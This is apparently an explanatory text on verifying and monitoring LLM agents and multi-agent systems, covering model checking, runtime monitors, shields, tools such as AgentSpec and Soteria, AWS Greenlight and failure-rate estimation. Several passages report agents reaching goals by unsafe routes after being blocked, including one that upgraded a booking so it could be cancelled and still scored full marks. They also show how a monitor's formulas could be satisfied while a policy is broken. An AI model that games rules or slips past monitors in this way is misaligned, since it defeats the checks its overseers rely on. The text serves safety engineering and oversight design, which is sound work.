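A model checker can also start from the forbidden situation and work backwards. With the faulty refund rules, two agents can be using the record only if, one step earlier, one was using it and another was waiting. Before that, both were waiting, then one was waiting and one was idle, and before that both were idle. The system starts with all agents idle, so the rules are unsafe for two or more agents. With the corrected rules, no waiting agent can start using the record while another is using it, so no permitted state leads to a violation and the search ends at once.

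*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) automates this search with a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. A description such as "one agent is using the record and another is waiting" allows for any number of further agents, so the method does not need a cutoff.

If agents act one at a time, the method finds every violation and reports no false ones, but it may run forever on a safe system. It always stops if the rules compare each agent's data only with fixed values. "My refund is at most $100" meets this condition, but "my quote is lower than another seller's" does not. If agents act simultaneously, a "safe" verdict is still always correct, but some reported violations may be impossible.

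Felli and colleagues tried the method on a tunnel shared by any number of priority trains and normal trains. A 2015 laptop took 6.7 seconds to prove that two trains are never in the tunnel together, and 58 seconds when there were four types of normal train. In another example, an unknown number of robots attack a position defended by a cannon. Going from three types of robot to four raised the number of solver calls from over 800,000 to 4 million.

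The computation needed therefore depends on the number of agent types, and each type can have any number of agents. For a firm in an open market, a million sellers who all follow the same known rules would be easier to analyse than ten who each follow different rules. But the firm doesn't know the sellers' rules, so its model should let them send any message the interface accepts.

### Controlled agents against the rest

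If the firm runs some of the agents and strangers run the others, the designer may want to know how many agents the firm needs. De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, provide a logic for such questions. Its central formula,

⟨⟨n, m⟩⟩ goal,

means that *n* controllable agents have a joint strategy that achieves the goal whatever *m* uncontrollable agents do.

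One example is a fortress with three gates, which falls only if attackers overpower all three. Ten defenders at a gate can hold it against any number of attackers. A gate with between two and nine defenders falls if the attackers there outnumber them, and a gate with fewer than two always falls. Nine defenders can hold the fortress against 11 attackers by placing three at each gate, but they cannot guarantee holding it against 12, who could send four to each. Ten defenders can hold the fortress against any number of attackers by all defending the same gate.

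The logic distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that for every number of attackers, some number of defenders is enough. The other is that a single number of defenders is enough against every number of attackers. Both are true of this fortress. But in a marketplace that rates sellers by majority vote, only the first is true, because *n* honest voters are sure to win only if there are fewer than *n* others. A dishonest seller who can register unlimited accounts can therefore outvote any fixed number of honest buyers.

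De Masellis and Goranko express the rules as conditions on how many agents take each action, using only addition and comparison of whole numbers. A computer can determine whether any statement in this kind of arithmetic is true, so their algorithm always gives an answer if the system has finitely many states. The tradeoff is that every agent must have the same available actions, with the same effects, so the logic cannot represent one seller who has special access.

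Bertrand and colleagues study a single agent that wants to reach a goal against an unknown number of opponents, who may collude. The agent can learn something about their number from what happens. Extra knowledge never makes the agent worse off. If it can succeed knowing only that it has at most five opponents, it can also succeed knowing that it has exactly three. The algorithms therefore need to store only the minimum knowledge the agent needs to succeed from each position. The algorithms solved games with up to thousands of combinations of position and knowledge in less than five minutes. An older algorithm was faster on some games that the agent could win, but it considers only one starting position. Knowing the minimum for every position could help a designer decide what an agent must find out before it commits to a course of action.

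### Proving components separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids searching a whole system at once. The designer proves that each component keeps a guarantee if certain assumptions are true, and then uses the guarantees of other components to establish those assumptions. For the refund agents, the proofs might fit together like this:

| Component | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Only one agent uses the record at a time | None about the agents |
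| Ledger | The customer's total is correct | Only one agent uses the record at a time |
| Refund check | No refund takes the total above $300 | The total is correct, and only one agent uses the record at a time |

The lock's guarantee satisfies the ledger's assumption, and the lock and ledger together guarantee what the refund check assumes, so the whole system stays within the daily limit. If each component has 1,000 states, the designer needs to search only 3,000 states rather than up to a billion joint states.

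The argument can fail if the assumptions are circular. Suppose the firm has two ledgers, and each copies its total from the other. Each is then guaranteed to be correct if the other is, but both can still be wrong. If a customer has received $270 and both ledgers show $180, both guarantees still hold, because the assumption behind each is false. An agent that trusts the ledgers will pay another $90 and exceed the limit.

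A circular argument can be sound if each component's guarantee depends only on what the other did earlier. Suppose two ledgers correctly start the day at zero, and each new total is correct if the other ledger's previous total was correct. Every total is then correct by induction. This reasoning does not extend to guarantees that something will eventually happen. If a buyer pays only after delivery and a seller delivers only after payment, each keeps a promise to act if the other does, but neither ever acts.

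*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar deadlock between two simulated agents in adjoining rooms. Each had to go through the same door to reach a target on the other side. They planned their shortest routes without considering each other, arrived at the door together and blocked each other permanently. In a second simulation, one agent kept chasing coins that the other reached first. Both problems also appeared when the agents had learned their behaviour separately, as agents from different vendors might.

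In the two-room example, each agent would have reached its target alone, but neither agent's specification covered meeting another agent at the door. Altmann and colleagues trace such failures to blind spots that overlap when a designer splits a specification for the whole system into one for each agent. Attempting an assume-guarantee proof would expose the gap, because the last step is to show that the agents' separate guarantees together imply the property required of the whole system, which they do not in this example.

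### Guarantees that hold with a certain probability

Guarantees about LLM agents can rarely be certain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three layers, in which each layer's guarantee holds with some probability and establishes the next layer's assumption. The example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents' rooms and bring water if needed. The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer checks whether conditions on the day allow the plan, and might block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls the robot's movements, for instance by limiting the force of its arm.

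If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the probability that all three hold is at least

p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

If each of the three layers works in 99% of runs, all three work in at least 97%. This bound holds however the failures are related. If they never coincide, something goes wrong in 3% of runs, and if they always coincide, in only 1%. But shared errors made the system less safe when a checker reviewed orders written by a model, because the checker was a backup. Here, each layer guards against a different danger, so all three have to work.

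Designers can calculate the exact probability that all three layers hold by multiplying the probability that the user layer holds, the probability that the operational layer holds if the user layer does, and the probability that the functional layer holds if both others do. But Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to estimate for LLM agents. Each step in a run depends on earlier ones, which rules out standard statistical methods, and the estimates go out of date when the underlying model changes.

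Bensalem and colleagues' claim that three layers are necessary is less convincing than the bound. They are right that some checks must wait for information, since nobody can check a seller's price before the seller names it. But they get the number three from their own division of safety into three kinds. Their design also covers only one agent. They think a version for several agents would need another layer to trace each incoming instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

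### Probabilistic model checking

When some steps in a system depend on chance and others on an agent's choice, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state across all the choices the other agents could make. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the actions available in each state and the probability of each result.

Suppose the firm's agent misreads a plain quote in 0.1% of cases and a quote with a charge hidden in a footnote in 2% of cases. If it misreads a quote, it overpays. If it reads a plain quote correctly, it completes the purchase safely. If it notices a hidden charge, it rejects the quote, and the seller may try again until it has made three attempts in all. Let xₖ be the highest probability of overpaying when the seller has *k* attempts left. Then x₀ = 0 and

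xₖ = max(0.001, 0.02 + 0.98 × xₖ₋₁).

The first number is the risk if the seller sends a plain quote, and the second is the risk if it hides a charge. This gives a risk of 2% with one attempt left, 3.96% with two and about 5.9% with three. The seller's best strategy is to hide a charge every time. With unlimited attempts, the risk would approach 100%, so the designer should end the negotiation after the first hidden charge, which would keep the risk at 2%.

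The result depends on the error rates in the model. If the agent actually misreads hidden charges 4% of the time, the risk over three attempts is 11.5%. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem by leaving probabilities as unknown parameters and checking whether a group of agents has strategies that work for all permitted values.

Riley used probabilistic model checking to restrict agents that learn by trial and error (*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, 2022). In one case study, robots had to patrol a site while avoiding areas of high radiation as far as possible. Riley used a simplified model of the site to find plans that met the safety requirements, and the robots then learned their detailed behaviour within one of those plans. The guarantee depends on the simplified model being accurate, and Riley added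 methods for cases where it is not or where the environment changes.

Counting agents also helps when behaviour is random. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) extends the probabilistic model checker PRISM with this technique to verify swarms.

### What a proof leaves open about an LLM agent

The agents in these models follow fixed rules and have a short list of states. An LLM agent has no such list, and its next action may depend on anything it has read, including a teammate's cheat, as in Vaid's experiments.

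The designer can avoid describing the LLM by letting the modelled agent request any action at any time. The corrected refund rules still prevent two agents from using the record at once, as long as software outside the LLM operates the lock. This proof holds however capable or dishonest the LLM is, but it covers only the routes to the record that the designer's model includes. It does not apply if an agent can also change the record through a database maintenance tool that the model omits. It also does not apply if the lock's real code differs from the model, which is a reason to check the code itself where it is small enough, as engineers do with explicit decision cores.

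If the modelled agent may do anything, the designer can prove very little about whether it will do its job, since it might keep the record forever or never pay a refund. To prove that customers get their money, the designer has to assume something about the LLM, for instance that it finishes 99% of cases within a minute. The firm has to measure that figure in tests, and measure it again whenever the LLM changes.

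The proof also does not cover whether a customer deserves a refund. If 1,000 people tell the agents a convincing false story about faulty goods, the agents can pay out $300,000 in a day without breaking the limit or using the same record at once.

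## Enforcing the limits while the agent runs

Separate software operates the lock on the refund record, so the lock works whatever the language model does. A runtime monitor checks each proposed action before it reaches the tools, which gives the same protection for any safety property that a program can check.

This limits the agent even when nobody can analyse its reasoning, as a short induction shows. Before the agent has done anything, its trace breaks no safety property. If the monitor permits each action only when the extended trace would still comply, then the trace complies after every action, however the agent chose it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says its own controls for agents can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

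The argument has four conditions:

- Every route to a tool passes through the monitor.
- The agent cannot change the monitor, its rules or its records.
- The monitor has all the facts that the rules mention.
- Nothing bad happens if the monitor blocks an action and the agent does nothing instead.

A monitor also can't make an agent act. For example, if a rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes, the monitor can't detect a missing read until the task ends.

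### Blocking, switching and shielding

Blocking is enough for the refund limits, because an unpaid refund never exceeds a limit. But a warehouse robot heading for a wall needs more than blocking, because it keeps rolling if a monitor refuses its next command.

The Simplex architecture, developed for control systems in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully analyse with a simple one that engineers have verified. In a mobile robot, for example, the complex controller normally drives, and the simple one can only brake. A switch gives control to the simple controller before the robot runs out of room to stop.

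Suppose the robot never exceeds 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², and has a switch that checks its position every 0.1 seconds. It can travel 0.2 m before the next check and then needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m to stop. If the switch hands control to the simple controller whenever the wall is within 1.2 m, the robot cannot hit it. The proof covers only the brakes and the switch, not the complex controller. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same structure, with the proper response as the simple controller.

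The firm could use this design to buy its monitors. A language model would negotiate, and the conceding rule would take over if the model proposed paying more than $180. A person can also be the fallback, as long as nothing goes wrong before they answer.

Simplex depends on one particular fallback. Shielding instead computes in advance the states from which the agent has some way to stay safe, and permits only actions that keep it in those states. This requires looking beyond the next step. Suppose the firm forbids refunds of more than $300 per customer per day and also forbids broken promises. A customer has already received $270, and the agent considers promising another $90 by the end of the day. Making the promise breaks neither rule, but the agent would later have to either exceed the limit or break the promise.

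```
A: $270 paid  --- promise $90 --->  B: $90 owed  --- pay --->  C: $360 paid
      |                                  |                     (forbidden)
      | refer to a person                | day ends
      v                                  v
E: case closed                      D: promise broken

(forbidden)
```

A monitor that looks one step ahead allows the promise, because it leads to state B, which breaks no rule. In B, the monitor blocks the payment, which would lead to C. The day then ends, and the agent is in D.

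A shield avoids this by working backwards. Let W₀ contain every state that breaks no rule. Then, for each *k*,

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ where some choice by the agent leads only to states in Wₖ.

The calculation stops when the set no longer changes. Here W₀ contains A, B and E. Both ways out of B lead to forbidden states, so the calculation removes B. The agent can still go from A to E, where nothing more happens, so A and E remain. The shield therefore blocks the promise and allows the referral. If an action could have several results, depending on what a customer or another agent does, all of them would have to lie in the remaining set.

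To make this calculation, the designer needs a model of what can follow each action, and that model is subject to state explosion. It also depends on assumptions about the environment. For example, if the agent has already paid a customer $200, promising another $90 looks safe, but it isn't if a human clerk can pay the same customer $50 before the agent keeps its promise.

Better bookkeeping sometimes makes the look-ahead unnecessary. If the monitor counts a promised refund as already paid, the promise in A would raise the total to $360, and the monitor could block it by checking only the next step.

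### Keeping the running total

For the firm's two refund rules, the monitor needs one number per customer, the total *T* for the day. When the agent requests a refund of amount *a*, the monitor checks that

a ≤ $100 and T + a ≤ $300.

If both are true, the monitor adds *a* to *T* and then calls the payment tool. Otherwise it blocks the refund and leaves *T* unchanged. One customer's requests might go like this:

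| Request | Verdict | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Pay | $100 |
| $120 | Block: over $100 | $100 |
| $90 | Pay | $190 |
| $80 | Pay | $270 |
| $40 | Block: total would be $310 | $270 |
| $30 | Pay | $300 |

*T* starts at zero and no step takes it above $300, so the customer never receives more than $300 through this monitor. The monitor updates the total before it pays so that a crash between the two steps cannot leave a payment uncounted. At worst, the total then includes a refund that the customer did not get, which is a nuisance but keeps to the limit. For the same reason, if the payment tool times out, the monitor should keep the amount in the total until it has confirmed that no money left the account.

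### Two monitors, one customer

Now the firm runs two refund agents, each with its own copy of this monitor. A customer approaches both, and each agent pays $100 twice.

| Payment | First monitor's total | Second monitor's total | Customer has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent pays $100 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Second agent pays $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| First agent pays $100 | $200 | $0 + $100 | $300 |
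| Second agent pays $100 | $200 | $200 | $400 |

Both monitors work as designed. Each agent has paid $200, which is under the $300 limit, but the customer has received $400. With *n* separate monitors, the customer could receive up to $300 × *n*. Locking the totals would not help, because the two agents never use the same total.

The monitors therefore have to share the customer's running total, including refunds an agent has promised but not yet paid. They must check and update it in a single step, as with the lock on the refund record. They must also agree on who counts as the same customer and when the day begins. They don't need to share the agents' conversations, and each can apply the $100 limit alone, since that depends only on the individual payment.

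When one agent's action can change the verdict on another agent's action, their monitors need a shared record of it. Without that record, each monitor counts only its own agent's actions, so the agents can together exceed a limit on their total. A monitor can also block a permitted action because a different agent took the required earlier step. Suppose a reservation must be looked up before it is cancelled, and one agent looks it up and passes the case to a second agent to cancel. The second agent's monitor finds no look-up in its own trace and blocks a legitimate cancellation.

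A shared ledger can slow the agents down because every refund has to wait for it. Fixed daily allowances avoid the wait but can block refunds that the limit would permit. As a compromise, each monitor can reserve $100 of a customer's limit at a time and return whatever it does not use.

In an open environment, the firm can arrange this only for its own agents, because it does not control the monitors on other parties' agents. It should therefore enforce its hard limits at a point that all its money must pass through, such as the payment system.

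### Research tools

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules that a monitor enforces. Each rule names a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent requests a refund, if the amount is above $100, the monitor blocks it. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, eliminated hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and achieved full compliance in automated driving. Each rule took milliseconds to check.

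Those results come from AgentSpec's developers. He et al. got weaker results when they compared AgentSpec with their own system, Soteria. Agents with AgentSpec kept every rule in 47% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures may be unfavourable to AgentSpec, because He et al. were testing a rival system and had translated their rules into its format. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a monitor's performance depends heavily on which rules its language can express and how well people write them.

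Agent-C enforces rules while the model is still writing a tool call, by excluding continuations that would break them. The model then writes a permitted call instead of having a finished one refused. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

A probabilistic monitor estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later. ProbGuard uses records of earlier runs to estimate the chance of moving from one state to another, and warns when the probability of reaching an unsafe state is too high. In a negotiation, the risk of overpaying might rise from 2% to 30% once a seller mentions a service contract, and the firm could have the agent pause and wait for a person whenever the risk exceeds 20%. In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. Household agents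 that used it behaved unsafely 65% less often and still completed 80% of their tasks.

A two-thirds reduction is useful, but it cannot replace a hard limit. The forecasts are also based on past behaviour, and sellers can change what they do. A firm should therefore use a forecasting monitor to decide when to call a person, and a monitor with fixed rules to protect its money.

None of these tools solves the problem of the two refund agents. Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems, including these three, and found that none had explicitly evaluated multi-agent safety. One of the other four, AgentProof, partly addressed it.

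### AWS Greenlight

Commercial products are beginning to use the same approach. AWS announced Greenlight in December 2026 and offers it in preview. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, the service checks each tool call against customer-approved rules and blocks calls that violate them. It denies access to all tools and network destinations by default, and it runs outside the agent's software so the agent cannot alter the rules.

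A language model drafts the rules from company documents and logs. Greenlight then applies automated reasoning, which uses logic to check every case in a model, to find conflicting rules and paths to resources the agent should not reach. Before accepting a change, staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. This is a practical way to catch rules that are too strict, but it is less useful for testing rules against new attacks, because the logs contain few examples of them.

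Lichtenberg (2026), in *A ‘Doctor Strange' moment for AI?*, reports that Greenlight "promises to mathematically prove" that an agent can't break its rules. According to Shawn Bice, an Amazon vice-president cited in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, the proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, so each company still has to choose the right rules. Bice also said that there was no miracle solution for AI safety and that Greenlight was one tool among several.

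*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, justified the product by pointing out how quickly small error rates add up over many steps. That is a good reason to worry about long tasks, but blocking an action does not by itself make the agent more likely to finish the task. The agent still has to find the right action after a block, and many mistakes break no rule.

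Help Net Security names Delta Air Lines among the companies that plan to use Greenlight, but reports no measured results. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems but has not yet done so. A firm with several refund agents should therefore ask whether the service can keep one running total across all of them.

### The verifier tax

When a monitor blocks an agent, the agent may never finish its task, or may finish it in some other unsafe way. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents completed tasks without breaking any rule. They ran 2,970 conversations on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

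They compared three designs. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject an action and explain why. The third also gave the verifier the company's policy. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the conversations with a verifier. A script later audited each full record for violations.

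The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. They often reached the goal by other unsafe routes. Recovery rates after a block ranged from near zero to 21%. The verifier also requires extra conversation and computing, which Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax". The table compares the simplest design with the one that had the policy.

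| | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier | Completed after a policy rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 6.1% |

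Without a verifier, the agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks safely, so the verifier did not cause the low scores and, if anything, helped slightly. The recovery rates are also close to the models' ordinary completion rates, which suggests the main problem was weak models rather than the blocks. The near-zero figure covers a narrower category of safety rejections in retail, and for GPT-OSS-20B it is based on three cases.

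The 94% figure also needs care, because it refers to GPT-OSS-20B's retail tasks, where at least 97% of the tasks completed with a verifier still contained a violation. A verifier that stopped nearly every forbidden action could not have left so many, so this one probably missed whole kinds of violation that the audit counted. One likely reason is that it checked each turn separately and kept no lasting record of the agent's safety status, like a refund monitor without a running total. Sah and colleagues recommend program checks that trace where the data in each call came from.

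Conversations with a verifier needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model and 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text processing. Allowing longer conversations barely helped. In a separate retail test, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased completion from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further gain.

Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion, although the study's own comparison points slightly the other way. They rate the certainty of that claim "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, which means that larger studies would probably find substantially different figures. They give the same grade to seven of the nine main claims in their survey, including perfect compliance with AgentSpec and Agent-C, and ProbGuard's early warnings. Nobody has replicated the verifier-tax figures, although on another benchmark the best agent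 completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting every safety constraint.

Dantas and colleagues also hypothesize that blocked agents might fail because a refusal puts the model in a situation that was rare in its training. The model would then make more mistakes, each leading to another unfamiliar situation. A known bound for such cases allows the number of errors to grow with the square of the task's length. That may happen in long tasks, but the effect in this study was small. Agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the verifier rejected something, compared with 21.3% of those without rejections or tool errors. Completion dropped to 7.7% when a conversation contained both a rejection and a tool error.

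### Whether verifying whole plans helps

Soteria lets a blocked agent revise its plan. Before calling any tool, the agent writes a plan as a diagram of states and transitions, with a condition on each branch. A program verifier then checks that every call meets its tool contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. For example, one plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked it within the past 24 hours, and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether the passenger has already flown, and the agent gets up to eight attempts to repair it.

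A shield preserves every safe option but does not ensure that the agent finishes. A verified plan allows fewer options, but every path ends in completion or a proper refusal. As the agent works, Soteria shows it the remaining steps. A monitor also checks each call against the whole trace, because the agent may depart from the plan or the verifier may have approved only part of it.

He and his colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks came from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and from a selection of long office and computing tasks in Toolathlon. The table gives the results for two of the models.

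| | Completed, no safeguards | Completed safely, no safeguards | Completed safely, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

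These figures are far better than those of Sah and colleagues, but Soteria accounts for only part of the difference. Even without safeguards, the four models completed 20% to 52% of the airline and retail tasks safely. Most of them were stronger than the models Sah and colleagues tested, and the two studies counted violations differently.

To find out which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

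| Design | Completed safely, GPT-5.4-mini | Completed safely, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| Plus verification | 46% | 32% |
| Plus ready-made, verified sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| Plus monitor | 60% | 62% |

Most of the gain came with the monitor, and verifying the plans added little by itself. For Gemini 3 Flash, total completion was 62% both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, so blocking made the completed tasks safe without reducing their number. This is good evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between safety and completion. However, they did not test the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much the plan helped agents recover from blocks.

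Over five further runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget for repairing plans, Soteria completed 50.8% of airline tasks safely and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Soteria had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run, a clearer advantage for Soteria.

Some of Soteria's benefit has little to do with safety. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information for a retail request and then passed the customer to a person. Soteria's plan specified which action to take. On Toolathlon, the same model completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without safeguards, although it completed more of them safely, so Soteria can still reduce task completion when tasks are long. In the airline and retail conversations, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent because it made a new plan at each turn. On Toolathlon, where a single plan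 was enough, it cost less than an unguarded agent.

Soteria's record of no violations shows only that no agent broke the formulas its monitor enforces, as a working monitor should ensure. The formulas may not cover everything the airline wanted. In a test without safeguards, an agent upgraded a customer's booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. The agent received full marks on the benchmark, though He and colleagues call upgrading in order to cancel an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit.

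Soteria's monitor would have stopped that agent, because the agent had not checked whether the passenger had flown. But the published cancellation rule accepts any earlier look-up that shows business class. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again, made the missing check and then cancelled would apparently satisfy every formula, and a plan with those steps could pass verification. To prevent this, the airline would need a rule based on the booking's class before the customer asked to cancel.

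## Estimating the risk that the proofs leave

A monitor cannot block a bad purchase that its rules permit. The firm's agent might pay $170 each for computer monitors that turn out to be refurbished. To decide whether to accept this risk, the firm needs to know how likely such purchases are and how much each could cost. The enforced limits cap the loss, since the payment system never pays out more than $36,000 for an order. If at most one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong, the expected loss is at most $36 per purchase. The firm has to estimate that one-in-1,000 rate from tests and records.

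### What a clean record supports

Suppose each purchase goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* purchases in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

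This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For the firm, 3,000 clean runs support an upper limit of 0.1% on the risk per run, and an upper limit of one in a million requires about 3 million clean runs.

The limit applies to the underlying rate of bad purchases, not to how many will occur. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people have wrongly treated three as a reasonable maximum for the number of future events. If the rate really were 0.1%, the next 3,000 purchases would include more than three bad ones about 35% of the time.

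One bad purchase in the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%. If the firm fixes the fault, it should restart the count from zero rather than just drop the failed run, because the fix may have introduced a new fault.

### Why testing runs out

Under the rule, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes a very long time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered systems that are allowed to fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before the first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

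Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t₀* hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* clean hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of 1,000 more and a 10% chance of 9,000 more.

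Fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, reaching the 130th failure took almost 12 times as long as reaching the 40th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between those two points.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet the same target. A buying agent is closer to this case than to flight software. If a simulated purchase takes a minute, 1,000 copies of the agent can complete 3 million purchases in 50 hours, though at ten cents per simulated purchase the testing would cost $300,000.

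Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when simulation makes many test runs practical, it matters more whether the test software and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. If the judging program misses half of all bad purchases, 3,000 apparently clean runs support a limit of 0.2% rather than 0.1%. If it can't recognise refurbished monitors, no number of runs will reveal whether the agent buys them.

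### What earlier evidence can add

An observer may have reasons to trust an agent before testing it. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior belief counts as *b* hours of clean running, and the probability of another *t* clean hours becomes

(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t).

For an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000 hours, *b* must be 999,000, which means the observer must have believed almost all of the claim before the test began.

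Such strong beliefs are hard to justify. A firm may point to the record of its development method. But if the method has met its target in all eight projects so far, and the firm had no earlier opinion of it, the probability of success in the ninth is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. A record from an earlier version of the agent is evidence only to the extent that the two versions are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity of software products.

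Proofs can help more, because they reduce what the tests have to cover. Once the payment system rules out any order above $180 a unit, the firm can use all its test runs to check for bad terms and bad goods.

### Small rates over many steps

The formula for a clean record also applies to the steps within a run. An error rate of 0.1% per step leaves a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. AWS's Matt Garman used this example when he launched Greenlight in December 2026, and ITWeb quotes him as giving "about a 35% success rate". Raising the chance to 99% would require an error rate of one in 100,000 per step, and it would take about 300,000 steps without an error to support that rate.

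The calculation assumes that every error ruins the run and that errors don't affect one another. An agent that corrects its mistakes does better than the calculation suggests, but Reid and colleagues warn that in long-term planning, early errors compound over every later step. The firm can avoid these assumptions about steps by testing complete purchases, since 3,000 with no bad ones support an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of bad purchases, however many steps each contains. Even at that rate, 1,000 purchases have a 63% chance of including at least one bad one.

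Repeated attempts also help anyone trying to cause harm, and how much they help depends on the consequences of failing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. The testers divide the task into milestones and start the agent just before each one. In one published test, a Gemini 1.0 model failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones.

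Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used those 40 failures to calculate how many attempts the agent can make while its chance of completing the task stays below 1% (at 97.5% confidence). It can make 169 if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

If the milestones are equally hard, the record is compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is about 0.00006. Such a streak can begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of at least one is just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress between attempts needs only four successes in total, and they don't have to be consecutive.

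A seller who needs several steps to trick the buying agent is in a similar position. If the agent keeps nothing from a failed conversation, the seller has to start again each time, and the same tests cover many more attempts.

These figures are valid only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use, whatever has happened before, is no higher than in the test. The tests do not check this condition, and an agent that learns from its failures may violate it.

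### Failures that come together

The rule of three also requires independent trials. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that five attempts at the same booking task tend to succeed or fail together, because most of the difficulty lies in the task. Suppose the firm's 3,000 clean runs consist of five attempts at each of 600 simulated deals. If all five attempts at a deal always have the same result, the firm has only 600 independent trials, and its limit is 0.5% rather than 0.1%.

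Agents that run the same model can also fail together in use. The table compares two extremes for 1,000 agents that each have a 0.1% chance of failing today.

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
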